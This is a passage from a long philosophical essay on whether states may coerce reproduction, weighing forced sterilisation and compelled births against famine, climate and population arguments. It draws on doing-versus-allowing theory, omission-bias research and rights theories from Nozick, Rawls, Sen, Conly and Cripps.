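Fiona Woollard, who reviews these attempts in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (2024), has made the fullest recent defence of the distinction. She thinks a person does harm when an unbroken sequence of facts leads from that person's behaviour to the victim's body or belongings, and allows harm when they are relevant only because they did not step in. She answers Howard-Snyder's objection to Quinn by arguing that your body is truly yours only if other people may not harm it against your will and you don't have to put it at their service whenever they need it. People therefore need both a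 constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her 2015 book, argues that her account still misses some clear cases of doing harm. Her account does cover forced sterilisation, because the surgeon cuts the woman's body.

Woollard's theory suggests that the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies only partly to a state. The constraint against doing harm protects a woman from forced sterilisation even when the surgeon works for the government. But the permission to allow harm exists to protect people's private lives from the demands of helping others, and a government has no private life. Famine relief burdens taxpayers, but taking some of their income is much less intrusive than taking control of their bodies. So a government can have a strong duty to prevent hunger and still have no right to do it by forced sterilisation.

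### Vaccines, salad dressing and blame

Some psychologists think people's dislike of causing harm is partly a mistake, which they call omission bias. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000, but most people wanted a rate well below 9.

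In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) used a story to test whether people judge causing harm to be worse than allowing it. John is at a restaurant with Ivan Lendl, whom he wants to beat in a tennis final, and knows that the house salad dressing contains something Lendl is allergic to. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, he is about to recommend it when Lendl orders it himself, and John says nothing. Of 33 people, 10 thought the recommendation was worse, 23 saw no difference, and nobody thought the silence was worse.

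Critics suspected that people noticed the contrast only because they read both endings. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested this in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* by showing 313 Americans one ending each. People still rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful inaction, by a little under half a standard deviation. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who read about the action would give the harsher rating about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, combined 21 samples and found an average effect of the same size. The plausible range for that average was wide, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results.

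The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions, which fits an earlier challenge by Connolly and Reb. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, they found that people's intentions depended more on how much they expected to regret a bad result than on omission bias. Expected regret led some to favour vaccination. There is therefore good evidence that people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, but much weaker evidence that this is why parents refuse vaccines.

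None of this settles whether the harsher judgement is correct. Calling it a bias assumes that the two harms are morally equal, which is what the philosophers disagree about. But the experiments give some reason to doubt the judgement. Jamison and colleagues found that people also thought John intended the harm more when he spoke than when he kept quiet, although he wanted the same thing in both endings. If the harsher judgement rests entirely on that error, it should disappear once people correct the error.

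The vaccine experiment is persuasive because the same child faces both risks, so a parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000 leaves the child in greater danger. This reasoning doesn't apply when a state sterilises a woman to prevent hunger, because she bears the harm and other people get the benefit. Someone can consistently think that the parent is making a mistake and that the state would be wrong to sterilise the woman.

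### Every policy is a choice

The American law professors Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* that governments can't use the distinction between causing a harm and allowing it, even if individuals can. Their example was the death penalty. They assumed, from a study that other economists strongly disputed, that each execution prevents about 18 murders. On that assumption, they argued, a government that chooses prison and rehabilitation without executions is making as much of a decision as one that adds executions, and more people die as a result.

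They imagine an absolute monarch who writes all the laws on murder and then, when her subjects kill each other, claims she is as free as a private person not to get involved. The claim is absurd, because her laws affect how many murders there are. They also consider two reasons why the distinction between causing and allowing harm might be reasonable for individuals, neither of which excuses a government. People who attack others usually have worse characters than people who stand by, and a duty always to help would leave nobody free to live their own life.

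The argument applies easily to births. A government might have to choose between a package of clinics and girls' schools and one that adds forced sterilisation. If the second would prevent more hunger, a government that chooses the first can't say that it did nothing. It owes people a reason for its choice, as it does when it leaves a dangerous road unrepaired.

But being answerable for a choice is different from having done the harm. Lee's *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* gives the example of speed limits. Congress repealed the federal limits in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. If allowing a death were the same as causing it, Congress would have killed those people. It is more accurate to say that Congress made a choice it should have to defend.

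Sunstein and Vermeule also deny that a state must try every milder measure first, because executions would prevent further murders whatever else the state did. An advocate of birth limits could likewise argue that force would prevent births that milder measures would not. But those are the births that parents would refuse to give up for money, so preventing them does the most harm.

Sunstein and Vermeule's argument is also about convicted murderers, while most of the people whom states have sterilised had committed no crime. The closest comparison is Foot's judge. Sunstein and Vermeule discuss a similar case, in which framing one innocent person would deter 18 murders, and object mainly on practical grounds. The state would have to keep the policy secret, and killing innocent people would weaken deterrence. Neither objection applies to forced sterilisation, which a state can carry out openly.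 They also accept that torture could be justified in principle if it prevented enough torture. *Killing in Good Conscience* argues that their reasoning would justify other state injustices, and forced sterilisation is an obvious candidate.

Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepts that governments have special duties to protect people. But she denies that failing to deter a murder is equivalent to carrying out an execution, because the state kills the prisoner on purpose. She compares the state to a mother who fails to protect her child from a violent boyfriend, who then kills the child. The mother had a duty to act and may be guilty of a serious crime, but she has not committed intentional murder unless she wanted the child to die. By the same reasoning, sterilising a woman differs from leaving births alone, because the state intends the sterilisation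 but not any hunger that follows from leaving births alone.

Lee thinks this reply is incomplete, because a purposeful harm may sometimes be the only way to prevent several accidental ones. If a reckless thief has 19 Picassos and will return them only if you burn the twentieth, you should probably burn it. He also thinks the distinction between doing and allowing is weaker for those with a duty to protect others, such as parents and governments.

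Lee argues that a government's power to protect people comes with conditions. A parent might send a child to summer camp on condition that the staff ask permission before giving any medicine, except in an emergency. The staff's duty to care for the child doesn't entitle them to ignore that condition, because the parent gave them the duty on those terms. Lee was writing about criminal punishment, but citizens have at least as much reason to set conditions on a state's power over reproduction. The governments at the 1994 Cairo conference accepted such a condition when they agreed that coercion has no part in family planning.

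### Choosing famine

During the Emergency, Indira Gandhi used the argument about inaction. In January 1976 she told a conference of doctors that some personal rights would have to be suspended for the sake of the nation's right to live. Three months later her health minister, Karan Singh, announced a new population policy, arguing that India could not wait for education and economic development to bring births down. On this view, a government that did nothing to lower births was choosing poverty and hunger.

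The famines that Western writers had forecast for India did not come. Where people did starve in those decades, the number of births was rarely the main cause. China's government caused the famine of 1959–61, in which between 15 and 45 million people died. Officials had seized too much grain from the villages, and the state exported about 4 million tonnes in 1959.

The Bangladesh famine of 1974 is closer to a harm that governments allowed. Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to more than a million. Amartya Sen found that there was more food per person that year than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Farm labourers had lost their wages because of floods while the price of rice rose, so they could not afford the food that was available. The United States had delayed food aid because Bangladesh was selling jute sacks to Cuba.

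Sen also found that no country with democratic elections and a free press had ever had a famine. Sunstein and Vermeule cite this as evidence that the public holds governments responsible for failing to act. They are right, but the public blames a government for failing to get food or wages to hungry people. A government can be fully responsible for that failure without having had a duty to prevent those people's births.

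### Lifeboats and triage

Other writers used the same forecasts to support the opposite policy, in which rich countries would let people starve now to prevent more deaths later. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, borrowed the idea of triage from army doctors, who treat the wounded they can save and leave the hopeless cases. The Paddocks classed India, Egypt and Haiti as countries that could not be saved, and thought the United States should send its grain elsewhere.

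Garrett Hardin made a similar case in 1974, in an essay on "lifeboat ethics". A lifeboat carries 50 people and has room for 10 more, while 100 others are in the water. If the passengers take everyone aboard, the boat sinks. If they take 10, they lose their margin of safety. Hardin thought they should take nobody, and that rich countries should treat poor ones the same way. He believed that without food aid, a famine reduces a population to what its land can feed, while aid lets it keep growing until a larger famine comes.

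In expected value, his argument depends on how likely the larger famine is. Suppose food aid would save 1 million people this year, and that their survival might lead to a later famine that kills 3 million. If the chance of the later famine is p, refusing aid saves an expected

3p − 1 million lives

so refusing is better only if p is greater than a third. The deaths this year are certain, and Hardin was relying on a forecast for the others.

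Paul Ehrlich endorsed both the Paddocks' triage of food aid and pressing India to sterilise fathers of three. These two policies are also hard to reconcile. If India's failure to limit births counts as choosing famine, then an American refusal to send grain counts as choosing the deaths that follow. Someone who puts no weight on the difference between doing and allowing harm can support both policies, but only by accepting that refusing food is morally the same as killing the people who starve.

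The British philosopher Onora O'Neill answered Hardin in *Lifeboat Earth* (1975). She started from the duty not to kill people without justification, rather than a duty to help strangers, which Hardin could have denied. If a lifeboat has enough food and water for everyone, a passenger who keeps so much from the others that they die has killed them, even if he says the supplies are his property. O'Neill thought the Earth was still a well-supplied boat. Its passengers were also connected, because companies in rich countries paid some workers too little to live on and helped to set the prices that poor countries received for their crops. She concluded that some famine deaths are killings.

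It is hard to show which deaths those are, and O'Neill's argument is weakest where a famine has little to do with foreign companies. Jeff McMahan's work on removing protection helps to separate the cases. Someone who stops providing aid that he must keep supplying himself generally lets the victim die, while someone who removes a safety net put up by another person does the harm. By this standard, a country allows deaths when it withholds its own grain but causes them when it blockades a port to keep out other people's grain.

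India's history since the 1960s also contradicts Hardin. During the droughts of 1965–67, the United States sent India about a fifth of the American wheat crop. President Johnson released it in small instalments to press the Indian government to reform farming and do more to lower the birth rate. India's population has nearly tripled since then, but life expectancy has risen from under 50 to about 72, and India now exports more rice than any other country. Hardin assumed that people saved by food aid would go on having large families, but Indian women now have about two children each. The Paddocks were not wrong about every country, since Haiti still suffers widespread hunger, which armed gangs have made worse. But if Washington had followed their advice on India, it would have let people starve to prevent a disaster that never happened.

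### Compulsory vaccination

Compulsory vaccination is a clear example of a state causing some harm to prevent much more. Smallpox killed about 3 in 10 of the people who caught it, while the vaccine killed one or two in every million people vaccinated for the first time. In an unvaccinated city of a million people where 1 in 100 caught the disease, smallpox would kill about 3,000. A government that required everyone to be vaccinated would cause one or two deaths. Most people think a government should do this, so they accept that a state may sometimes cause harm to prevent harm.

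Justice Holmes relied on this comparison when he upheld Carrie Buck's sterilisation, but the two policies differ in many ways.

| | Compulsory vaccination | Compulsory sterilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The person vaccinated, and people around her | Other people |
| Harm to the person | Usually a sore arm, very rarely serious illness | Certain loss of the ability to have children, plus the risks of surgery |
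| How a refusal harms others | Directly, by infection, often within weeks | Through land, taxes or emissions, over decades |
| Usual penalty for refusing | A fine, or exclusion from school | The operation itself |
| Who has to comply | Nearly everyone of a given age | People whom officials choose, often the poor |
| If the forecast is wrong | Millions of people had a needless injection | People lost children they wanted |

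The benefit to the vaccinated person matters a great deal, because most people who comply are safer for it. But it can't be the whole explanation. Many countries vaccinate boys against rubella, which is usually mild in children, largely to protect unborn babies. People accept this because the injection is such a small burden on the boys.

The penalty for refusing also matters. When the European Court of Human Rights upheld compulsory childhood vaccination in the Czech Republic in 2021, it noted that the state could not vaccinate anyone by force. Parents who refused had paid a modest fine, or their children had lost a nursery place.

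The hardest case for this comparison is India's campaign against smallpox, in whose last years some vaccination teams broke into houses and held people down. India had its last case in 1975, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated worldwide in 1980. Many people would defend even this coercion, though it came just before the Emergency's sterilisation drives and used some of the same methods. The villagers whom the teams held down gained protection from a deadly disease and lost nothing permanent.

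A government could make a birth limit more like vaccination by requiring a removable contraceptive implant instead of an operation. This would avoid most of the surgical risk, and many women could still have children after the implant came out. But unlike a vaccine, which doesn't stop people from living as they had planned, a compulsory implant works only by stopping a woman from having a child she wants.

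## Can consequences outweigh the right to decide how many children to have?

The governments at the 1994 Cairo conference called the decision about how many children to have a basic right, but they didn't say whether a state may override it to prevent a disaster. Philosophers who take rights seriously disagree about this, and their theories differ most clearly when the size of the threat changes. Suppose that births at the present rate will leave people slightly poorer in thirty years than they would have been, or lead to serious damage from climate change, or cause a famine that will certainly kill 10 million people.

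### Four theories and three threats

Utilitarians judge policies by total welfare, so they value rights as a means to it. Governments that respect rights usually do better than those that don't, which makes respecting rights a good rule. But a utilitarian would break the rule whenever doing so would clearly raise total welfare, even if the threat is not grave. Suppose a billion people would each lose $50 a year, and a million forced sterilisations would prevent it. Each sterilisation would save other people $50,000 a year, and a utilitarian could accept that trade. Fear of the state and abuse by officials also count as losses and might reverse the result, but a woman's protection would still depend on the calculation.

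The American philosopher Robert Nozick rejected such trades in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as constraints on what anyone may do, not as goals to promote. Suppose a police chief could stop rogue officials from sterilising five women only by ordering the sterilisation of a sixth. Under Nozick's constraint, the chief may not give the order, even though it would reduce the number of violations from five to one. On this view, neither slower growth nor climate damage could justify forced sterilisation, though the state could make polluters compensate the people they harm. In a footnote, Nozick said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether constraints give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

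That footnote matters a great deal in the famine case. Amartya Sen pointed out that a huge famine can happen without anyone violating the rights Nozick recognised. The farm labourers who starved in Bangladesh in 1974 had lost their wages, but nobody had robbed them. Without the exception for catastrophe, their deaths would involve no violation of rights under Nozick's theory.

The philosopher John Rawls gave basic liberties priority over economic gains. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he wrote that "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty", which rules out using force to prevent slower economic growth. Climate damage could justify force only if it threatened the basic liberties of later generations. Rawls thought the priority applied only in societies rich enough for people to make use of their liberties, so it might not apply if famine were certain.

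Rawls's list of basic liberties includes freedom from physical assault but doesn't mention the freedom to decide how many children to have. His theory therefore protects a woman from forced sterilisation more clearly than from a tax on a third child. He later wrote in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that China's harsh limits on family size had been unnecessary, because equal justice for women is the most effective way to slow population growth.

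Sen proposed a goal-rights system, which counts the violation of a right as a bad consequence, in addition to any suffering it causes. He imagined a woman who could warn a friend about a planned racist beating only by breaking into another person's room to learn where the friend was. Nozick's constraint forbids the break-in. A utilitarian would have to count the attackers' enjoyment as a reason not to prevent the beating. Sen's system permits the break-in because the beating would violate a much weightier right than the right to privacy. If people also have a right not to starve, then under Sen's system a state considering force to prevent a famine would have to weigh that right against the right to decide how many children to have.

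| | Slower growth | Serious climate damage | Certain famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Force, if the total gain exceeds the total harm | Force, on the same test | Force, on the same test |
| Nozick | No force | No force, but polluters owe compensation | Left open |
| Rawls | No force | Force only if later generations would lose basic liberties | Possibly, if the priority of liberty lapses |
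| Sen | Almost never, because the violated right outweighs a small gain | Only if the damage violates weightier rights and milder measures fail | Yes, if force would work and nothing else would |

Only utilitarianism can easily justify using force to prevent slower economic growth, which is the harm that Enke, Coale and Hoover calculated. Even if their figures were right, a state that accepted any of the other theories could not use those figures to defend compulsion.

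### Placing the threshold

Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism still hold the threshold view, that a moral constraint must give way when enough lives are at stake. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore compared a constraint to a dam, which holds back rising water until it spills over the top.

It is hard to say how bad the consequences must be before they outweigh the right. Another legal philosopher, Larry Alexander, objected that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If a state may sterilise people by force to prevent 10 million deaths but not to prevent 9,999,999, one more life at risk changes what the state may do to somebody else. Defenders can reply that many useful boundaries are arbitrary at the margin, such as the voting age. That answers the puzzle about one extra life, but the lack of a clear boundary also causes a practical problem. A government that wants to use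 force can commission a forecast that predicts more deaths, whereas it can't change a person's age to get around a voting law.

Listing the threats that could justify coercion doesn't settle when consequences outweigh the right to decide how many children to have. Andersson and colleagues quote Onora O'Neill's view that only major harm can justify coercive population policies, such as "threats of war, famine, disease, poverty, pollution or overcrowding". Famine is a demanding condition, but poverty and overcrowding are common enough that Indira Gandhi's government could have met this test in 1976, as could most governments in history.

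A fixed threshold also doesn't determine how much force is permissible once the threat passes it. One solution is to require that force prevent some multiple of the harm it causes. Suppose the multiple is 100 and a forced sterilisation counts as a tenth of a death. Sterilising a million women then counts as 100,000 deaths, and the state must prevent 10 million deaths to justify it. But the same rule would let a state sterilise one woman to prevent ten deaths, which most supporters of a constraint would reject. They would need both the multiple and a minimum size of disaster below which force is never permitted.

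An analyst could use the same ratio to weight harms the state causes more heavily than harms it allows. Critics therefore say that this kind of threshold view is just consequentialism with a heavier penalty for the state's own violence. Requiring the disaster to reach a minimum size weakens this criticism, because small gains can then never add up to a justification.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a reason for excluding small gains. He imagined a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought the rescuers should not wait for the match to end, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint comparable to the technician's. By the same reasoning, a billion losses of $50 could never justify sterilising anyone, but deaths from famine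 could, because each victim has a complaint at least as strong as the sterilised woman's.

Probability makes the threshold even harder to set. A 1% chance of a famine that kills 100 million people has an expected toll of 1 million deaths. If the threshold is 10 million deaths, the famine's worst case exceeds it but its expected toll does not. If the worst case were enough, almost any alarming story could justify force. Using expected value is safer, but forecasters can still be as wrong as Ehrlich was. A cautious threshold would therefore require both a very large harm and strong evidence that it is coming.

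### The case for limits

Some defenders of birth limits avoid the threshold problem by denying that people have a right to as many children as they like. In *One child*, the American philosopher Sarah Conly (2016) considers two grounds for claiming such a right. One is that having them is necessary for a decent life. She accepts for the sake of argument that most people need to raise a child, but thinks one is enough, just as a right to food doesn't include a right to lobster and champagne.

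The other ground for this right is autonomy, the freedom to live by one's own values. Conly replies that this freedom does not extend to doing devastating harm. Nobody has a right to falsely shout "fire" in a crowded theatre, or to practise a religion that requires human sacrifice. She thinks a world of 11.2 billion people, which the United Nations then projected for 2100, would be harmful enough to remove the right to a second child.

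The comparison with food is weaker than it looks. A right to food requires other people to supply food, but not lobster. They would still need a good reason to stop someone from eating a lobster she had caught herself. Conly's argument about need therefore shows at most that other people don't have to pay for a second child. Whether they may stop someone from having one depends on the argument about harm.

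The argument about harm depends on the population forecast, as Conly accepts. According to *Sarah Conly, One Child*, a review of her book, she presents her conclusion as conditional on overpopulation being as harmful as she believes. The United Nations now expects about 10.2 billion people in 2100, a billion fewer than the projection she used.

It also isn't obvious that a single birth does devastating harm. Conly replies in *Featured Philosop-her* (2015) that someone who throws a lighted match into a house already soaked in petrol is responsible for the fire, even if the match alone would have done nothing. That is a fair point about shared responsibility, but it applies to more than births. By Murtaugh and Schlax's method, an extra American child adds about 562 tonnes of carbon dioxide if emissions per head keep falling. The average American would take 33 years to emit that much at the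 2018 rate, so a childless person who emitted twice the average for 33 years would do as much extra damage. Conly's argument supports a duty to limit one's total harm, and having a large family is only one way to exceed the limit.

Kates argues from the history of rights. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher behind much modern liberalism, thought that God had commanded people to preserve human life and that marriage existed for procreation. Once the religious premise is removed, Kates sees no reason to treat having children as a separate fundamental right rather than as part of a general right to liberty, which a state may restrict when it conflicts with other people's right to life. She points out that Article 29 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already allows limits that protect the rights of others and the general welfare.

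She prefers to start from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that self-interested people would give up their natural freedom for security under a ruler. If unrestricted births make everyone worse off, she thinks, rational people would exchange unlimited freedom to reproduce for a licence to have a limited number of children. She adds that a state could offer people a pension in return for giving up that freedom, and that where husbands and relatives press women to have many children, a limit could free some women to have the smaller family they want. If nothing else could prevent an environmental catastrophe, she would accept even methods that violate people's bodies.

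Hobbes is difficult to cite in support of that last point. He thought nobody could give up the right to resist people who come to kill, wound or chain him, because nobody could expect to gain by such a promise. Hobbes's ruler could still order a sterilisation, but the woman would have no duty to submit. If the point of the contract is to protect its members from violence, a clause that lets the state operate on them against their will needs a much stronger justification than a licence does.

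Later developments have also weakened Kates's evidence. She cited ecologists who estimated that the United States could feed at most 350 million people a reasonably varied diet. The country now has about 340 million people, exports large amounts of food and turns about a third of its maize into fuel.

The philosopher Philip Cafaro, who wants a smaller world population, is more hesitant about force. In *Climate Ethics and Population Policy* (2012), he asked whether coercion is ever justified and argued for voluntary measures. Discussing Conly's book, he notes that environmental dangers may be serious enough to outweigh a claim to a second child, if not now then later. The best reason to act before a threshold is reached is that, if even Sen would reconsider reproductive freedom to prevent great misery, it might be better to limit that freedom while there is still time.

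### Families, outsiders and bodies

Sen answered part of this case by drawing on John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone who is offended by it. Sen applied this to families, arguing that a couple's stake in whether they have a child differs in kind from an outsider's wish that they shouldn't.

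Cost-benefit analysis normally ignores the difference between disliking what other people do and being harmed by it. Suppose a couple would pay $800 to be allowed a third child, and 1,000 neighbours would each pay $1 to stop them. The analysis favours the neighbours by $200. If the neighbours simply dislike large families, Mill would give their $1,000 no weight. If the child would raise each neighbour's taxes by $1, they have a legitimate complaint, but it is small compared with the couple's loss of the chance to have another child.

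Mill thought outsiders' losses could count, and his remark doesn't show otherwise. In the same book he defended laws that forbade couples to marry unless they could support a family. A defender of birth limits can therefore agree with him about meddling neighbours and still argue from real harms such as climate damage.

Enforcement is a greater obstacle, because officials can prevent a particular birth only by acting on a woman's or a man's body. Police can take back a stolen car, but if a couple ignore a fine and conceive, a state that insists on full compliance has to force the woman to have an abortion. Conly rejects this, saying that a woman who has no right to a second child still may not be forced into surgery, just as a landowner may not shoot a trespasser in a distant field even if nothing else would stop him. She would use schooling, contraception and tax penalties, preferably in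 proportion to income. She accepts that some people will pay and have the child anyway, since the law against theft doesn't stop every thief either.

Her argument therefore supports penalties, which can also be coercive if heavy enough, but it doesn't justify what officials did in India or China. Feminist critics of population control make the same distinction. Kates reports that the political theorist Rosalind Petchesky accepts that society could legitimately regulate reproduction under real equality, but holds that a woman's right over her body would rule out forced operations even then.

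*Beyond the one-child policy*, a reply to Conly, objects that tax penalties reach only people who earn enough to pay tax, and that families now form and separate in ways that would make any limit hard to administer. Like Livingstone, the British philosopher Elizabeth Cripps (2015) worries about the children in large families, since penalties on parents can deprive a third child of necessities. Her partial solution is to provide schooling, meals and health care directly to every child and recover the cost from the parents later through tax.

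### Tragic choices and hard choices

Cripps largely accepts that a right to have children doesn't cover unlimited numbers. She defends a secure opportunity to raise at least one child, and thinks the wish for more becomes less of a need as the number grows. A mountaineer who wants to climb every mountain in the world might feel just as thwarted as a parent who wants six children, but society doesn't owe him the expeditions. However, she thinks a large family can be a need for women who can gain respect only through children, and for couples whose children may die or who will have nobody else to support them in old age. She therefore rules out even payments and penalties until these families have schooling, security and health care.

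She distinguishes tragic choices, in which every option is morally terrible, from hard choices, in which every option is wrong in some way but at least one is not terrible. Having to kill one innocent person or another is tragic, while having to lie to one person or break a promise to another is hard. Forced abortion and sterilisation are terrible options, as is leaving children without basic necessities. Taxes on large families, moderate interference in family life, and relying on future technology to make up for population growth are hard options.

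Cripps fears that a later generation could face a tragic choice between force and mass deprivation, but she denies that this justifies force now, partly because of uncertainty. In the United Nations' 2015 projections, about half a child fewer per woman lowered the population in 2100 from 11.2 billion to 7.3 billion, and about half a child more raised it to 16.6 billion. As long as such modest changes in family size matter this much, a government can't claim that force is its only option.

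This also answers the argument for acting early. Cripps uses a version of the precautionary principle with three conditions. The possible outcome must be terrible, the process that would cause it must be understood and already under way, and the burden of avoiding it must not be excessive. Contraception, schooling and cleaner technology meet the last condition, but forced sterilisation doesn't. Someone who thinks the coming disaster would be far worse than any programme of force could call the burden proportionate, but would need the strong evidence that past forecasters lacked.

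### Sen's four questions

Sen thought that people who reject an absolute right to decide how many children to have must look at the facts before they can defend coercion. In *Fertility and Coercion*, he discusses four questions, and coercion is justified only if all four have favourable answers.

| Question | Answer that would support force | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How urgent is the harm? | A grave harm is nearly certain and will come before other measures take effect | The famines forecast for the 1970s did not come, and fewer births would slow warming only a little this century |
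| Would births fall anyway? | No, or far too late | Births have fallen in nearly every region, though women in sub-Saharan Africa still have about 4.3 children each |
| Does force work? | It prevents many births that milder measures would not, at a tolerable cost | Estimates for China's one-child rule run from 50 million to about 400 million |
| Does anything else work? | Neither voluntary family planning nor ways of dealing directly with the harm would be enough | Schooling and contraception lower births, and other measures can reduce hunger and emissions |

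Kates disputes the answer about alternatives, arguing that Kerala's success followed some two centuries of social reform and that women in strongly patriarchal countries can't wait that long. But her own example of Iran counts against her. Fertility there fell from about six children per woman during the 1980s to 2.26 by the end of the 1990s. The government supplied free condoms and pills, required couples to attend a class on contraception before they married, and withdrew some maternity benefits from families with more than three children. Some of this was pressure, but Iran lowered its fertility without mass forced operations, even though it was far from treating women equally.

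The answers also tend to conflict. Force works too slowly to prevent a disaster ten years away, and if the disaster is sixty years away, other measures have time to work. Force could pass all four tests only in unusual conditions, such as on an island with 1,000 people, land that can feed 1,200, no trade, no way to leave and no way to grow more food. If education and payments had failed and the population kept growing, the islanders would face certain famine within a generation. Most threshold views would then permit some compulsion, and a removable contraceptive would be far easier to defend than surgery. No large country has been in that position, because people in large countries can trade, migrate and improve their farms.

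### If the state may limit births, may it compel them?

The cost-benefit argument for limits says that a state may override parents because their children impose costs on other people. In a country with a shrinking population, a birth may benefit other people instead. Bryan Caplan estimated that an American child pays about $83,000 more in taxes than it costs the government. If a woman would need $60,000 to be willing to have another child, the birth brings a net gain of $23,000, and the same argument would justify forcing her to have the child.

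A payment of $60,000 would achieve the same result without force. But payments would also achieve the result of birth limits without force, and people who defended forced limits did not accept that as a reason to use only payments.

The larger the estimated benefit of a birth, the more coercion cost-benefit reasoning can justify. *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike*, a 2025 essay in favour of higher birth rates, cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that the United States should be willing to spend between $300,000 and $730,000 for one extra birth. Those figures come from dividing the government's debts and promised payments by the number of citizens. They are almost certainly too high because, as the essay notes, an extra child will also expect a pension. But a government that accepted them and cared only about totals could justify compelling almost any woman to have a child.

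Defenders of birth limits have tried to accept limits while rejecting forced childbearing. Kates thinks that forcing women to bear children is such a serious assault on their liberty and bodies that only an unimaginably grave harm could justify it. She argues that refusing to have children threatens nobody's welfare or survival, whereas having too many can. This is true of one person's refusal, but one person's large family doesn't threaten humanity either. Kates's case for limits is about what happens when everyone makes the same choice. South Korean women now have about 0.8 children each, which makes each generation about 38% as large as the one before. At that rate, after three generations only about 5 or 6 babies would be born for every 100 born now. Kates could answer that this decline is slow and reversible, and that migrants could fill the gap. Those are good answers, but opponents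 of birth limits could have given similar ones.

A better defence uses the distinction between causing harm and failing to help. On this view, parents who have a child might harm other people, while a woman who has none merely fails to benefit them, and states may stop people from doing harm without forcing them to do good. Conly could consistently make this defence, but anyone who has argued that a government causes famine by leaving births alone could not, because that argument rejects the distinction.

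The remaining defence is that pregnancy is long, painful and sometimes fatal, so no benefit to others entitles the state to require it. This is a very good reason to reject compelled births, but forced sterilisation and forced abortion are also attacks on women's bodies. A consistent position is to let the state use modest taxes and payments to encourage more or fewer births, but not force.

In *When it comes to childbearing, coercion cuts both ways*, Cafaro describes a Chinese couple whom officials pressed into giving up their nine-month-old daughter because her birth had broken the rules. He also describes a woman in Niger who had four children in less than eight years and secretly visited a clinic for contraceptives after her husband refused to let her use them. Cafaro thinks both women lost the same right to decide, one to the state and the other to her husband. He affirms that right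 for all women and couples but holds that people have a duty to use it with restraint.

In *After the Spike* (2025), the best-known recent argument for more births, the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso also reject compulsion. They argue that world population will peak and then shrink without limit unless birth rates rise, and that a stable population would be better. They accept that births affect everyone and compare them to pollution, which no reasonable person would leave entirely to individual choice. Yet they insist that parenthood must be a free, personal choice. They try to reconcile these claims by proposing to change the conditions in which people choose. The law leaves pregnancy to women in both France and South Korea, but French women have more than twice as many children on average, and Spears and Geruso think better support for parents could make larger families more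 attractive.

They also argue that force fails, and the essay on their book quotes their conclusion that "population control has never controlled the population". Nursing Clio (2025) reports that they cite American sterilisation laws, India, China and Romania. This is partly right about the long run, since Romania's birth rate had fallen back within two decades. But it is too strong as a general rule, because researchers credit China's 1970s campaign with a substantial part of that decade's fall in fertility, and a government might still find a more effective method. If force were wrong only because it failed, a coercive method that worked would be acceptable.

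Reviewers disagree about Spears and Geruso's moral position. Catholic World Report's reviewer regrets their insistence on reproductive freedom, including their belief that nobody should be compelled to have an unwanted child. Washington Monthly's reviewer welcomes their position, noting that people can worry about population decline without holding conservative views on reproductive freedom. The charity Population Matters, in its review *After the Spike*, thinks the book's alarm about decline is exaggerated, but supports making parenthood easier and says no state should pressure people to have children. In *Rethinking Population Policy*, a viewpoint published in November 2026, Dabak and colleagues complain that governments rarely state the values behind their population policies. They ask the same questions about measures that raise births and measures that lower them, including who decides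 and at what cost.

Other writers deny that low birth rates do enough harm to raise the question. Earl, Hickey and Rieder (2017), in *Fertility, Immigration, and the Fight Against Climate Change*, argue that moderately low fertility can be compatible with economic growth, because a country with fewer children can spend more on educating each one. If fertility falls too far, they propose letting more young people move from poorer countries to ageing ones such as Japan, whose population began shrinking in 2011. Immigration is a good alternative to compelled births for several decades, but it can't work indefinitely if births fall below replacement everywhere, because there would eventually be too few young migrants.

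Sen's questions therefore apply to compelled births as well, though the answers may be less reassuring. Birth rates show little sign of recovering on their own, and payments have raised them only slightly. Spears and Geruso concede that nobody yet knows how to stabilise a shrinking population. If milder measures failed to raise births, people who opposed forced limits only because such measures were available would have to reconsider their opposition to coercion, but people who opposed them because the state has no right to use a woman's body would not.
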